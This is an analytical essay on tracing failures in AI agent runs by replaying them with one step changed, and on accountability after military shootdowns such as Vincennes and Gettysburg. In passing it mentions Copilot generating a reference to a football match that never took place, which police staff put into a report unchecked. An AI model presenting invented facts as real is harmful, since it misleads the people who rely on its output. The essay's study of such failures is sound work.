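The definition of a decisive error refers to a run that never happened, and many methods only reason about how that run would have gone. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues that researchers should execute the run by restoring the agent to the same state and changing only the suspected cause of the failure.

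Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, built a test around this idea. Their agents work in the simulated back office of an online shop, handling refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. The test uses 62 failed runs, which average 66 steps, and treats each one as follows:

1. A diagnosing model reads the log, knowing that the run failed, and proposes one replacement action at one step.
2. A program restores the shop to its state before that step by repeating every earlier action and checking that each result matches the log exactly.
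3. The program carries out the replacement, and the original agent continues alone. This happens five times.
4. The program repeats the procedure five times with the agent's original action.

The score is the success rate with the repair minus the success rate without it. The fourth stage serves as a placebo, which is needed because agents choose their actions partly at random, so a second attempt may succeed without any fix. When Canale and Soulis restarted runs at random steps with the original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. If that rate applied at every step, an analyst who ran five continuations and accepted a single success as proof would wrongly identify a harmless step as the decisive error 80% of the time.

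Grok 4.7 raised the success rate the most of the 13 models, by 51.3 points, but no difference between models was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Repairs at the step that most other models chose gained 48.1 points on average, compared with 30.5 points at other steps, so agreement on a step tended to indicate a better place to repair that run. However, the models that agreed with the others most often were not reliably the best at repairing runs. GPT-6 Astra chose the consensus step most often, on 87% of runs, but ranked eighth.

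In one of the 62 runs, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries, and its email to the customer was missing or incomplete. The models proposed different repairs:

| Repair | Successes with the repair | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the email at step 43 (nine models) | 4 or 5 out of 5 | 1 out of 5 |
| Look up a particular order at step 34 (two models) | 3 out of 5 | 0 out of 5 |
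| Change a refund at step 42 (one model) | 0 out of 5 | 3 out of 5 |

The last repair made matters worse. The first two show that the formal definition is incomplete when outcomes are random. Correcting step 34, the earlier step, works only some of the time, so an analyst has to decide how large an improvement makes a step decisive. A stricter requirement could move the decisive error from step 34 to step 43.

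Replay also requires an exact copy of the earlier state. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), researchers could exactly replay 80 of 111 runs by coding agents. The others printed values that changed each time, such as random tokens, and the researchers dropped them because continuing from a different state would have tested a different run.

Researchers can check human labels by replaying the run, where replay is possible. For *TrajAudit* (2026), two people marked the earliest decisive error in failed coding runs, agreeing with a kappa of 0.78. The annotators then corrected the marked steps and let the agents resume. If a resumed run succeeds, the marked step contributed to the failure, but correcting a different step might also have worked.

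### Two faults, or none

Suppose the Reader misreads the stock figure and another agent has given the supplier an old delivery address. If only the stock figure were corrected, the parts would go to the old address, and if only the address were corrected, the Buyer would still cancel the order. Since no single correction would make the run succeed, it has no decisive error under the formal definition. An analyst who replayed the run with one repair at a time would find neither agent at fault.

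*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) handles such combinations with the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit. The analyst averages the gain from each repair over every order in which the faults could be repaired. If the analyst repairs the stock figure first, that repair gains nothing, and repairing the address then produces a success. In the other order, the gains are reversed, so each fault receives half the credit. The number of continuations grows quickly with the number of suspect steps. Ten steps have 1,024 combinations of repairs, and running each combination five times takes 5,120 continuations.

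Runs with several errors are common. Naagarajan and Streif report that 81% of the 143 traces in another benchmark, TRAIL, had more than one marked error, although many of those errors may have been harmless. In ReplayRCA, every model failed to repair the same 5 of the 62 runs. Those runs might have contained two faults that were each enough to cause failure, or the models might have missed a repair that would have worked.

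Faults of omission cause a different difficulty, because the log may contain no step that made failure unavoidable. Naagarajan and Streif studied agents that served simulated customers of an airline and a shop, and looked for the first database change after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. Only 66 of 596 failures, or 11%, contained such a step. In most of the rest, the agent gave up while it could still have succeeded. Across other agents and tasks, the share of failures with such a step ranged from 0% to 87%.

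When there is no such step, the convention is to label the point where the agent gave up, usually at the end. In three sets of runs where most failures were omissions, always choosing the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time. On failures with a step that replay could verify, it did little better than chance. A high score on a benchmark made up mostly of omissions may therefore reflect familiarity with the labelling convention.

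An omission can still be easy to repair. When models in ReplayRCA chose the final step on their own, the agent succeeded 90% of the time, mostly because one action was missing at the end. A more accurate record of an omission would list the missing action and the period in which somebody could have taken it. For the Gettysburg, it would list a cease-fire order and the nearly five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

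Omissions are also easy to overlook. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that 75% of failures in its tests of multi-agent systems produced a plausible but unusable answer and no error signal. An analyst who searches a log for error messages would miss all of these failures.

### When one of the steps is a person

Nobody can return a captain to an earlier state of mind the way a program can restore a database. Once he knows that the aircraft was an airliner, he cannot judge the same display again without that knowledge. If he is asked what he would have done with a better display, his answer is a recollection, and it may be self-serving.

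Investigators can still replay the machines around the operator. They could run the recorded radar data and IFF replies through corrected software to see what his screen would have shown. If the label would still have been "unknown", the software repair would not have helped him. If it would have changed to "friendly", the repair would have put the right information on his screen, but investigators still would not know whether he would have held fire.

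To estimate the effect on the decision, investigators could put other officers in the captain's seat. Suppose 20 officers see the original display and 14 fire, while another 20 see the repaired display and 4 fire. The repair reduced firing by 50 percentage points, with the first group serving as the placebo. This is stronger evidence about officers with similar training than about one captain who had been fighting speedboats for several minutes and trusted the man who was shouting at him.

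Using a language model to play the person would be cheaper, but the choice of model can affect the result. Naagarajan and Streif tested a program that detects failed runs from the text of the conversation. When they changed the model that played the customer but kept the same agent, the program's score fell from 0.81 to 0.55, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

The substitutes should also not know how the run ended. In a second ReplayRCA test, models monitor the same failing runs as they unfold and may replace one action, without being told whether the run will fail. GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it diagnosed the failures afterwards, but by only 30.6 points when it monitored the runs live. The other three models given both tests showed no clear difference. Hindsight can therefore make a repair easier to find, so an investigator cannot assume that a mistake that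 is obvious in the log was obvious at the time.

### What the log should contain

Many logs record what agents and people said but omit what an investigator needs to interpret it. Four additions would help most in chains that include people.

Every figure or statement should carry a link to the reading, document or message it came from. In the stock example, anyone could follow a link from the spreadsheet to the right line of the report and see the figure 150. Links would also show whether several reports came from the same source. Admiral Crowe could not establish this for the reports that the airliner was descending. A statement without a link would be easy to spot as something an agent or person had added.

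The log should preserve the screen as the person saw it, including the selected track or the open document, because a database shows what was available but not which part was on the screen. If a language model wrote a summary, the log should keep the exact version the person read, because the model may word a new one differently. Even this does not prove that the person took the information in, as the German experiment with the life-support system showed.

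The Gettysburg case showed that a missing signal means little without a record of whether the equipment could have received one. Similarly, an AI agent's log should show whether a search returned nothing because there was nothing to find or because the connection failed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that without checks on the measuring equipment, an analyst can mistake a measurement error for a model failure.

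Recordings should have synchronised clocks. On the Vincennes, 20 to 30 seconds passed between the first report of a descent and the decision to fire. If the clocks on two recordings may each be off by 15 seconds in either direction, an investigator can't be sure of the order of events less than 30 seconds apart. The log should also include which messages an agent or person had received before acting, since that can establish the order even when the clocks disagree.

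Replaying the AI agents also requires the version and settings of each model, the results its tools returned, and saved copies of the system's state. Canale and Soulis cite earlier work in which full records and a reproducible environment improved attribution.

The log should also show who made the diagnosis. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes keeping a program's proposed attribution separate from the one a person signs. The best programs still miss the labelled step in about half of the easier Who&When runs, so a later reader needs to know whether anyone checked the program's answer before acting on it.

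## Tracing accountability through the chain

A good log can show where an error entered a chain and who could have stopped it, but not whom to punish, who should explain the failure in public, or who should pay the victims' families.

In the invented case of the returning fighter, the software failed to match a correct IFF reply, an operator labelled the track "unknown", the coordinator wrongly reported a probable missile, and the captain fired. All of them, and whoever wrote the software, contributed to the shot, but they differ in other ways.

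| Person | Able to prevent the shot? | At fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer | Yes, if testing would have revealed the defect | If a careful programmer would have found it |
| Operator | No, because the reply never reached the screen | No |
| Coordinator | Yes, by asking the carrier | If the circuit was working and there was time to ask |
| Captain | Yes, by holding fire | If there was good reason to doubt the report |

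The table leaves out what each person or institution owes afterwards. The captain may owe the public an explanation even if the decision was reasonable, and the government may owe the aircrew's families money even if nobody was at fault.

### The withdrawn censure

Rear Admiral Fogarty recommended no disciplinary or administrative action against anyone for the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains his report and his superiors' responses. General Crist agreed that Captain Rogers had decided correctly on the facts he had, but issued a letter of censure to Rogers's adviser on air threats for not making sure the information he gave the captain was accurate.

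Admiral Crowe recommended cancelling the letter, and Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci had it withdrawn on 19 August 1988. Crowe judged that the adviser's performance was not culpable. He also pointed out that such a letter is meant to be a private lesson and stay off an officer's record, which was hardly possible after so much publicity. The publicity was a reason to correct the adviser in another way, but it has no bearing on whether he should have looked at his console.

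The reviewers' reasons for excusing each man do not fit together well. Crowe excused Rogers because a captain has to rely on subordinates, and the adviser had relied on subordinates too. Fogarty suggested that stress might explain the false reports of a descent. Each excuse is plausible, and the 290 deaths do not prove that anyone was at fault. But Crowe also wrote that the adviser or the ship's anti-air warfare coordinator should confirm important reports, particularly ones that change just before the captain fires. Either the adviser already had that duty and failed in it, or the Navy had sent the ship into a busy air corridor without a rule it needed.

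Carlucci told reporters that the question was whether the mistakes were critical and "whether they were due to culpability or negligence", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*. He said the inquiry had found that they were not. This answer treats two separate issues as one, since how much a mistake affected the outcome does not show whether the person who made it was careless.

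Crowe assigned the principal responsibility to Iran for letting an airliner take off towards a gun battle. He also called the flight crew's failure to monitor the distress frequency "significantly negligent", although he thought that nobody had told the crew about the battle. Fogarty had found that the warnings were ambiguous and that the pilot was probably too busy to hear them. Crowe made no allowance for the pilot's workload, though he made generous allowance for that of the Vincennes crew.

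### Compensation without an admission

The United States decided to pay the victims' families although it had found none of its own people at fault. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Availability of the Judgment Fund for Settlements with Foreign Countries* (1989) explains that the President had offered the payments *ex gratia*, without a legal obligation to pay, "for humanitarian reasons".

The government still needed a lawful source for the money, because the Defense Department's ordinary claims laws exclude claims arising from combat. In May 1989, Iran had sued the United States at the International Court of Justice under two civil aviation treaties. The Justice Department concluded that this suit allowed the government to use a fund for settling lawsuits. The Attorney General would have to find that paying was in the interest of the United States, but would not have to find that anyone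 had done wrong.

The International Court of Justice never decided which government was right. According to the Court's *Aerial Incident of 3 July 1988*, the United States objected to its jurisdiction, and in 1994 the two governments asked it to postpone the hearing while they negotiated. They settled in February 1996. The Court's *Settlement Agreement* provides for $131.8 million, including $61.8 million for the heirs of 248 Iranian victims. It records the United States' "deep regret" but sets no legal precedent and contains no admission of liability.

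Briscoe, in *U.S. Settles In Downing Of Iranian Jet*, reports rates of $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others. At those rates, $61.8 million covers exactly 164 wage earners and 84 others. The payments therefore depended roughly on what each family had lost, not on anyone's degree of fault. American officials said the other $70 million settled unrelated banking claims. Iran's news agency reported that $30 million of the total was for the aircraft, but the Americans denied this.

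Payment here took more than seven years, even though paying without proof of fault should spare families a long dispute about who made which mistake. The families still had no ruling on whether the attack was lawful.

### A different standard for the Gettysburg

The two American inquiries used almost the same words to reach opposite conclusions. Crowe wrote that, given what was in Rogers's mind, there was "no other prudent or responsible course". The investigators of the Gettysburg shooting called the captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent", as TWZ quotes them. (Task & Purpose prints "reasonable" instead of "responsible".)

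Crowe judged Rogers by what Rogers believed. The Gettysburg investigators judged the captain's decision by all the information available to him, and held that he could have understood and reduced the problems with his equipment and crew. A console beside Rogers displayed the airliner's true altitude, so he would have fared worse under the investigators' standard. The Gettysburg's captain would have fared better under Crowe's, because he believed that missiles were approaching.

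The investigators added that "action at multiple levels" could have prevented the shooting and that some of the decisions constraining the captain were beyond his control. The Navy relieved Captain Justin Hodges of command in January 2025, but accounts of the inquiry do not establish that the shooting was the reason. Marine Corps Times reports that officials declined to specify any other measures. A senior officer told reporters that the Navy had acted against all the operators involved, but said, "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world."

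The Navy was more open about another accident on the same deployment, a collision between the carrier Harry S. Truman and a merchant ship that injured nobody. In the statement that mentions only "appropriate accountability actions" in general, U.S. Fleet Forces Command announced that the Navy had relieved the carrier's captain because it had lost confidence in his ability to command. The Navy therefore decides case by case whether to keep penalties secret.

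In April 2023, Iran's judiciary announced prison sentences for ten people over the loss of Flight PS752. The commander of the missile unit received the longest term, 13 years, whereas the Canadian forensic team had stressed the responsibility of the senior officials who left the airspace open.

### Whether the commander answers for everything

Under US Navy Regulations, a commanding officer's responsibility for the ship is absolute. A captain may delegate authority but remains responsible for what subordinates do with it.

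The case for this rule holds even when the captain made no mistake. A captain chooses who stands watch and which drills the crew practises, and one who knows that no excuse will count has a strong reason to ask about a failing IFF before it matters. The rule also stops officers from each blaming the next person down, as they did after the Vincennes shooting. And the public knows whom to question while investigators are still working out the details.

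Command alone is a poor basis for punishment. The captain of the Gettysburg could have insisted on better handovers, but he could not rewrite the Aegis software or give the strike group more time to train together. If a navy punishes captains regardless of what they did, other officers cannot learn from the penalty what to do differently, and a captain who discovers a mistake has a reason to hide it.

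A navy can keep most of the rule's benefits by treating removal from command as a loss of confidence and requiring proof of fault for anything harsher. It should also apply the rule above the rank of captain. Vice Admiral Wikoff applied it to himself when he wrote that he had failed to assess the strike group's total risk. His admission gave the public a partial answer, though it does not show whether he faced consequences.

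### Control, knowledge and the responsibility gap

Most philosophers tie responsibility to control and knowledge. Aristotle held that people deserve praise or blame only for voluntary acts, and that compulsion or ignorance can make an act involuntary. He did not excuse people who were to blame for their own ignorance, such as those who got drunk. The rule is fair, and it is practical because a penalty can only change the behaviour of people who could have acted differently.

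In *Preserving a combat commander's moral agency*, Hew applies this idea to command systems. He begins with the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese messages by matching their symbols to a rulebook. His answers are correct, but he understands none of them. Hew argues that a commander who handled the symbols on a screen this way would not be a moral agent, someone who can deserve praise or blame for an action.

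Hew adds that a commander must be able to check that the sensors are working and that the crew is using them correctly. If the designers provide no way to check, the commander is not responsible for believing a false display. A commander who could check and chooses not to is responsible for the resulting ignorance.

This test separates errors on the Vincennes that an inquiry might otherwise treat alike. Under it, the adviser has no excuse, because his console showed the true altitude. The operator who typed in track number 4474 has a stronger excuse, because the computer had released that number without alerting anyone. Hew compares the number to a "dangling pointer", a programmer's term for a reference that still works but now leads to the wrong thing. On the Gettysburg, the new watch could hardly have suspected that the "unknown" label was unreliable, because nobody had told them about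 the IFF.

Hew's argument about symbols is harder to apply. He could not establish that Rogers himself had handled information without understanding it, since that would require knowing what was in Rogers's mind. Hew's examples show meaning being lost as information passed between people and machines, which helps to explain the mistake. But Rogers understood that firing would kill whoever was in the aircraft. Hew also acknowledges that if a system deprives a commander of moral agency, there is no established way to reassign the responsibility to those who designed or approved it.

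The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed for what a machine does. People usually hold a machine's operator or manufacturer responsible because one of them can predict and control its behavior. But a machine that keeps learning in use may follow rules that its makers never wrote and its operator cannot foresee. Neither has enough control to deserve the blame, and the machine cannot bear it. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines or accept a gap in responsibility.

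The usual reply is that someone who cannot predict a machine's next action may still know that it is unpredictable, and so can be at fault for giving it control of a weapon. This closes much of the gap in responsibility, but perhaps not all of it. A machine that developers test carefully and commanders use within sensible limits may still cause harm that is nobody's fault. Even then, a government can explain what happened and compensate the victims, as it can after any accident without a culprit.

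The air defence cases are poor examples of Matthias's responsibility gap. The Patriot system classified the British Tornado as a missile using fixed criteria that some people had written and others had approved. A language model is closer to what he had in mind, because its developers cannot foresee every sentence it will produce. But when Copilot generated a reference to a football match that never took place, police staff put it in a report without checking it.

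### Whether designers and organisations escape blame

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist, worried more about blame reaching the wrong person than about there being too few people to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An operator who had little control over a system can take the moral and legal blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. Elish's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and its pilots lost control.

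There is a strong case for assigning more responsibility to designers and organisations. They can test a system for months, while a captain may have minutes to decide, and one of their decisions can affect every ship in a fleet. They also determine what the operator can see. Bode and Watts write that operators of air defence systems have "minimal but impossibly complex" roles and are unintentionally "set up to fail".

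Elish's description fits only if the operator nearest the failure had little control over it, and an analyst has to establish that separately. The case of the Gettysburg's captain resembles a crumple zone because he took most of the public blame for a shooting in which a fleet-wide software defect played a part, but the investigators also found that he could have reduced the risk.

It can also be hard to find one culpable designer. Hundreds of engineers, testers and officials may work on a system over several decades, each making small decisions that seemed reasonable at the time. Holding the organisation responsible avoids this search, because an organisation can pay compensation, publish its test results and repair the defect. The Navy has paid for corrections to Aegis, but it has not publicly explained who accepted the faulty software and on what evidence.

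Philosophers and political scientists have proposed conditions that would prevent this problem before a system enters service. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, set out two:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings.
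- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for its effects.

The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado arguably met neither condition. Its commanders had good reason to spare a friendly aircraft coming in to land, but the software treated the aircraft's descent as a sign of a missile. The developers knew that the system sometimes misclassified tracks, but the crew deciding whether to fire did not. A human authorised the shot, but that was not enough for control in this sense.

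The tracing condition is open to abuse. An organisation could claim to meet it by having an officer attend a briefing and sign a form, which would make the officer a crumple zone in advance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require real understanding, but the organisation that wants to use the system will often decide whether the officer has it. Tracking also raises the problem of whose reasons count. A designer may want the system to catch every missile, while a pilot may want it to hold fire when in doubt.

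Bode and Watts set three conditions for meaningful control, all of which concern the moment of use: the operator must understand the system, know the situation and be able to scrutinise the output. They add that the operator should be able to abort the attack, and they want international law to make the three conditions a limit on developing autonomous weapons.

The main objection to such a law is that a crew may have only seconds to stop a low-flying missile, so a duty to scrutinise every target could rule out the only defence that works. People could instead exercise control earlier, when they decide where and when to switch on the automatic mode. That is a reasonable answer for a ship alone in open water with missiles approaching, but it is less convincing after the Patriot losses of 2003, when Patriots were operating on settings suited to a heavy missile attack in airspace full of friendly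 aircraft.

Even if a system meets all three conditions, its operator can make a bad decision. Rogers's adviser could have checked the altitude but did not. Meeting the conditions makes it fairer to blame an operator in his position.

### What a degree of responsibility measures

The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to put a number on causal responsibility in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). An event's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

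1/(*k* + 1)

where *k* is the fewest other changes needed before the outcome depends on this event. An event that makes no difference under any such changes scores 0.

| What happened before the launch | *k* | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Three checks failed, and any one of them would have stopped it | 0 | 1 for each check |
| Two people made false reports, and either report was enough to cause it | 1 | 1/2 for each report |
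| Five consoles showed "hostile", and the captain needed only two | 3 | 1/4 for each console |

In the top row, correcting any one check prevents the launch, so no other change is needed. In the middle row, withdrawing one report doesn't prevent the launch while the other remains. An analyst has to make one change, removing the other report, before the launch depends on the one that is left. In the bottom row, three of the other consoles have to change before the launch depends on a given console.

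The scores of the three failed checks add up to 3, so they are not shares of a total. The Shapley value, which divides a single unit of credit, would give each check a third. The scores also do not depend on the order of events, whereas a search for the decisive error picks out the earliest step.

A high score does not imply fault. If one of the three checks failed because an officer was asleep and another because a radio had broken, both failures would score 1. The take-off of Flight 655 also scores 1, because the Vincennes could not have shot the airliner down if it had stayed on the ground. Crowe relied on this causal connection when he blamed Iran for letting the aircraft leave. To show fault, he also needed to establish what the Iranian authorities knew about the battle and what they could reasonably have done.

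A low score does not imply innocence either. Suppose two officers each knowingly send a false report, and either report is enough to cause the launch. Each report scores 1/2. If a third officer does the same, each score falls to 1/3, but the first two officers are no less guilty.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected given what they believed before acting. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a blame of 1/10.

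The same calculation could apply to an operator who goes off watch without mentioning that the IFF is failing. If he thinks there is a 2% chance that a launch will depend on his warning, his blame is 0.02, even if a launch later does depend on it and his responsibility is 1. If a careful operator would have put the chance at 20%, an inquiry could use 0.2 instead. Neither figure accounts for whether giving the warning was his job or how much effort it would have taken.

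### How people divide blame

People's judgements partly follow this formula. In *Spreading the Blame*, Gerstenberg and Lagnado (2010) had participants play a counting game in a team with three computer players and then assign responsibility for the team's result. When the researchers varied how the individual answers combined into that result, participants' ratings changed accordingly, and Chockler and Halpern's model predicted the ratings better than the alternatives did.

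The formula treats a person and a machine alike, but people assigning blame do not always do so. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, described to participants fatal accidents involving cars with two drivers, each a person or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine, but when a person and a machine both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less than the person.

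This finding supports Elish's concern, because air defence disasters often combine a fault in the equipment with a person's failure to catch it. Participants were not necessarily wrong to blame the person more, since they may have thought that human drivers have a duty to pay attention, which machines cannot have. But Awad and colleagues feared that juries who reason this way would put too little pressure on manufacturers to fix their cars.

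More recent work suggests that an AI can also increase the blame on a person by detecting what that person missed. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked more than 1,300 American adults to act as jurors in a patient's lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. In the version about a brain bleed, 56% sided with the patient when there was no AI, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and 73% when the AI had detected it. The difference between 56% and 50% was not statistically significant. Telling participants how often the AI made mistakes tended to help the radiologist.

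A reviewer who expects such reactions has a reason to accept the AI's warnings. Rejecting a correct warning is legally dangerous, while missing something the AI also missed is no worse than missing it without an AI. In medicine, the likely result is unnecessary tests. In air defence, an officer who is afraid to overrule an alarm might fire on a friendly aircraft. An inquiry could reduce this pressure by publishing how often the system's alarms are false, so the public can see why a competent officer might have doubted one.

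People may also use machines to escape blame. Ahmed and colleagues warn of "moral outsourcing" in defence, in which decision-makers under stress hand ethical and legal responsibility to an AI that seems objective. Their review describes this risk but does not measure it. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022), people who delegated a harmful decision to a machine avoided punishment more easily than those who delegated it to another person.

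Delegation can also change how people behave. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues paid participants according to the die rolls they reported. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, but fewer than 20% were honest when they could instead set a machine's goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. The experiment measured conduct rather than blame, and cheating for small sums is far removed from firing a missile. Still, the results suggest that vague instructions to a machine let people obtain a result they would be reluctant to produce themselves. Recording the exact instructions would make this harder to hide.

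### Candour and public answers

Investigators depend on people to report what recordings don't capture, such as what they thought a display meant. People who fear for their careers have a reason to leave out their own mistakes. Civil aviation therefore separates finding causes from assigning blame. Under Annex 13, the international standard for accident investigations, the sole objective of an investigation is prevention. In the United States, NASA also runs a confidential reporting scheme, and aviation regulators generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation.

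The Vincennes inquiry did not offer that protection. Fogarty designated Rogers, his adviser and the tactical action officer as parties to the investigation, and could recommend discipline. They might have testified more candidly in a separate safety inquiry, although sincere confusion could explain most of the conflicts between their testimony and the tapes.

A blame-free inquiry requires an investigator outsiders can trust. Annex 13 normally gives the task to the country where the aircraft crashed, so Iran investigated its own forces' attack on Flight PS752. The Association of Families of Flight PS752 Victims objected that this put those responsible in charge of the inquiry. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, writes that accidents in conflict zones account for a disproportionate share of investigations that never produce a full public report. Doubts about the investigators' independence can also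 slow an investigation or narrow its scope when state bodies are implicated.

In March 2026 the UN's civil aviation organisation changed Annex 13 to keep conflicts of interest from halting or compromising investigations (ICAO, 2026). Canada's transport minister told the families that the amendment stresses the need for a safety investigation after an aircraft is shot down. The change should help after attacks on airliners, but it does not cover a navy investigating the loss of its own fighter.

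Withholding the outcome also does harm. Members of the aircrew the Gettysburg had fired on shared their accounts with squadron mates, and a third party posted them on social media. Investigators found that the aircrew were upset because they saw little accountability and no action to prevent a repetition. The Navy could protect witness statements and still publish the kind of penalty it imposed in each case, the level of command at which it imposed it, and the failure that led to it. Readers would then know what "multiple levels" meant in practice without learning any junior operator's name.

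Separate proceedings can serve both safety and discipline. A safety inquiry can promise not to pass on what people tell it about honest mistakes, while a disciplinary inquiry gathers its own evidence of recklessness or concealment. Whether staff report mistakes also depends on which conduct the disciplinary inquiry punishes. If West Midlands Police punished staff merely for using Copilot, others would learn to hide it. Punishing someone who knowingly let a false result stand, as one staff member is alleged to have done, would give them a reason to speak up.
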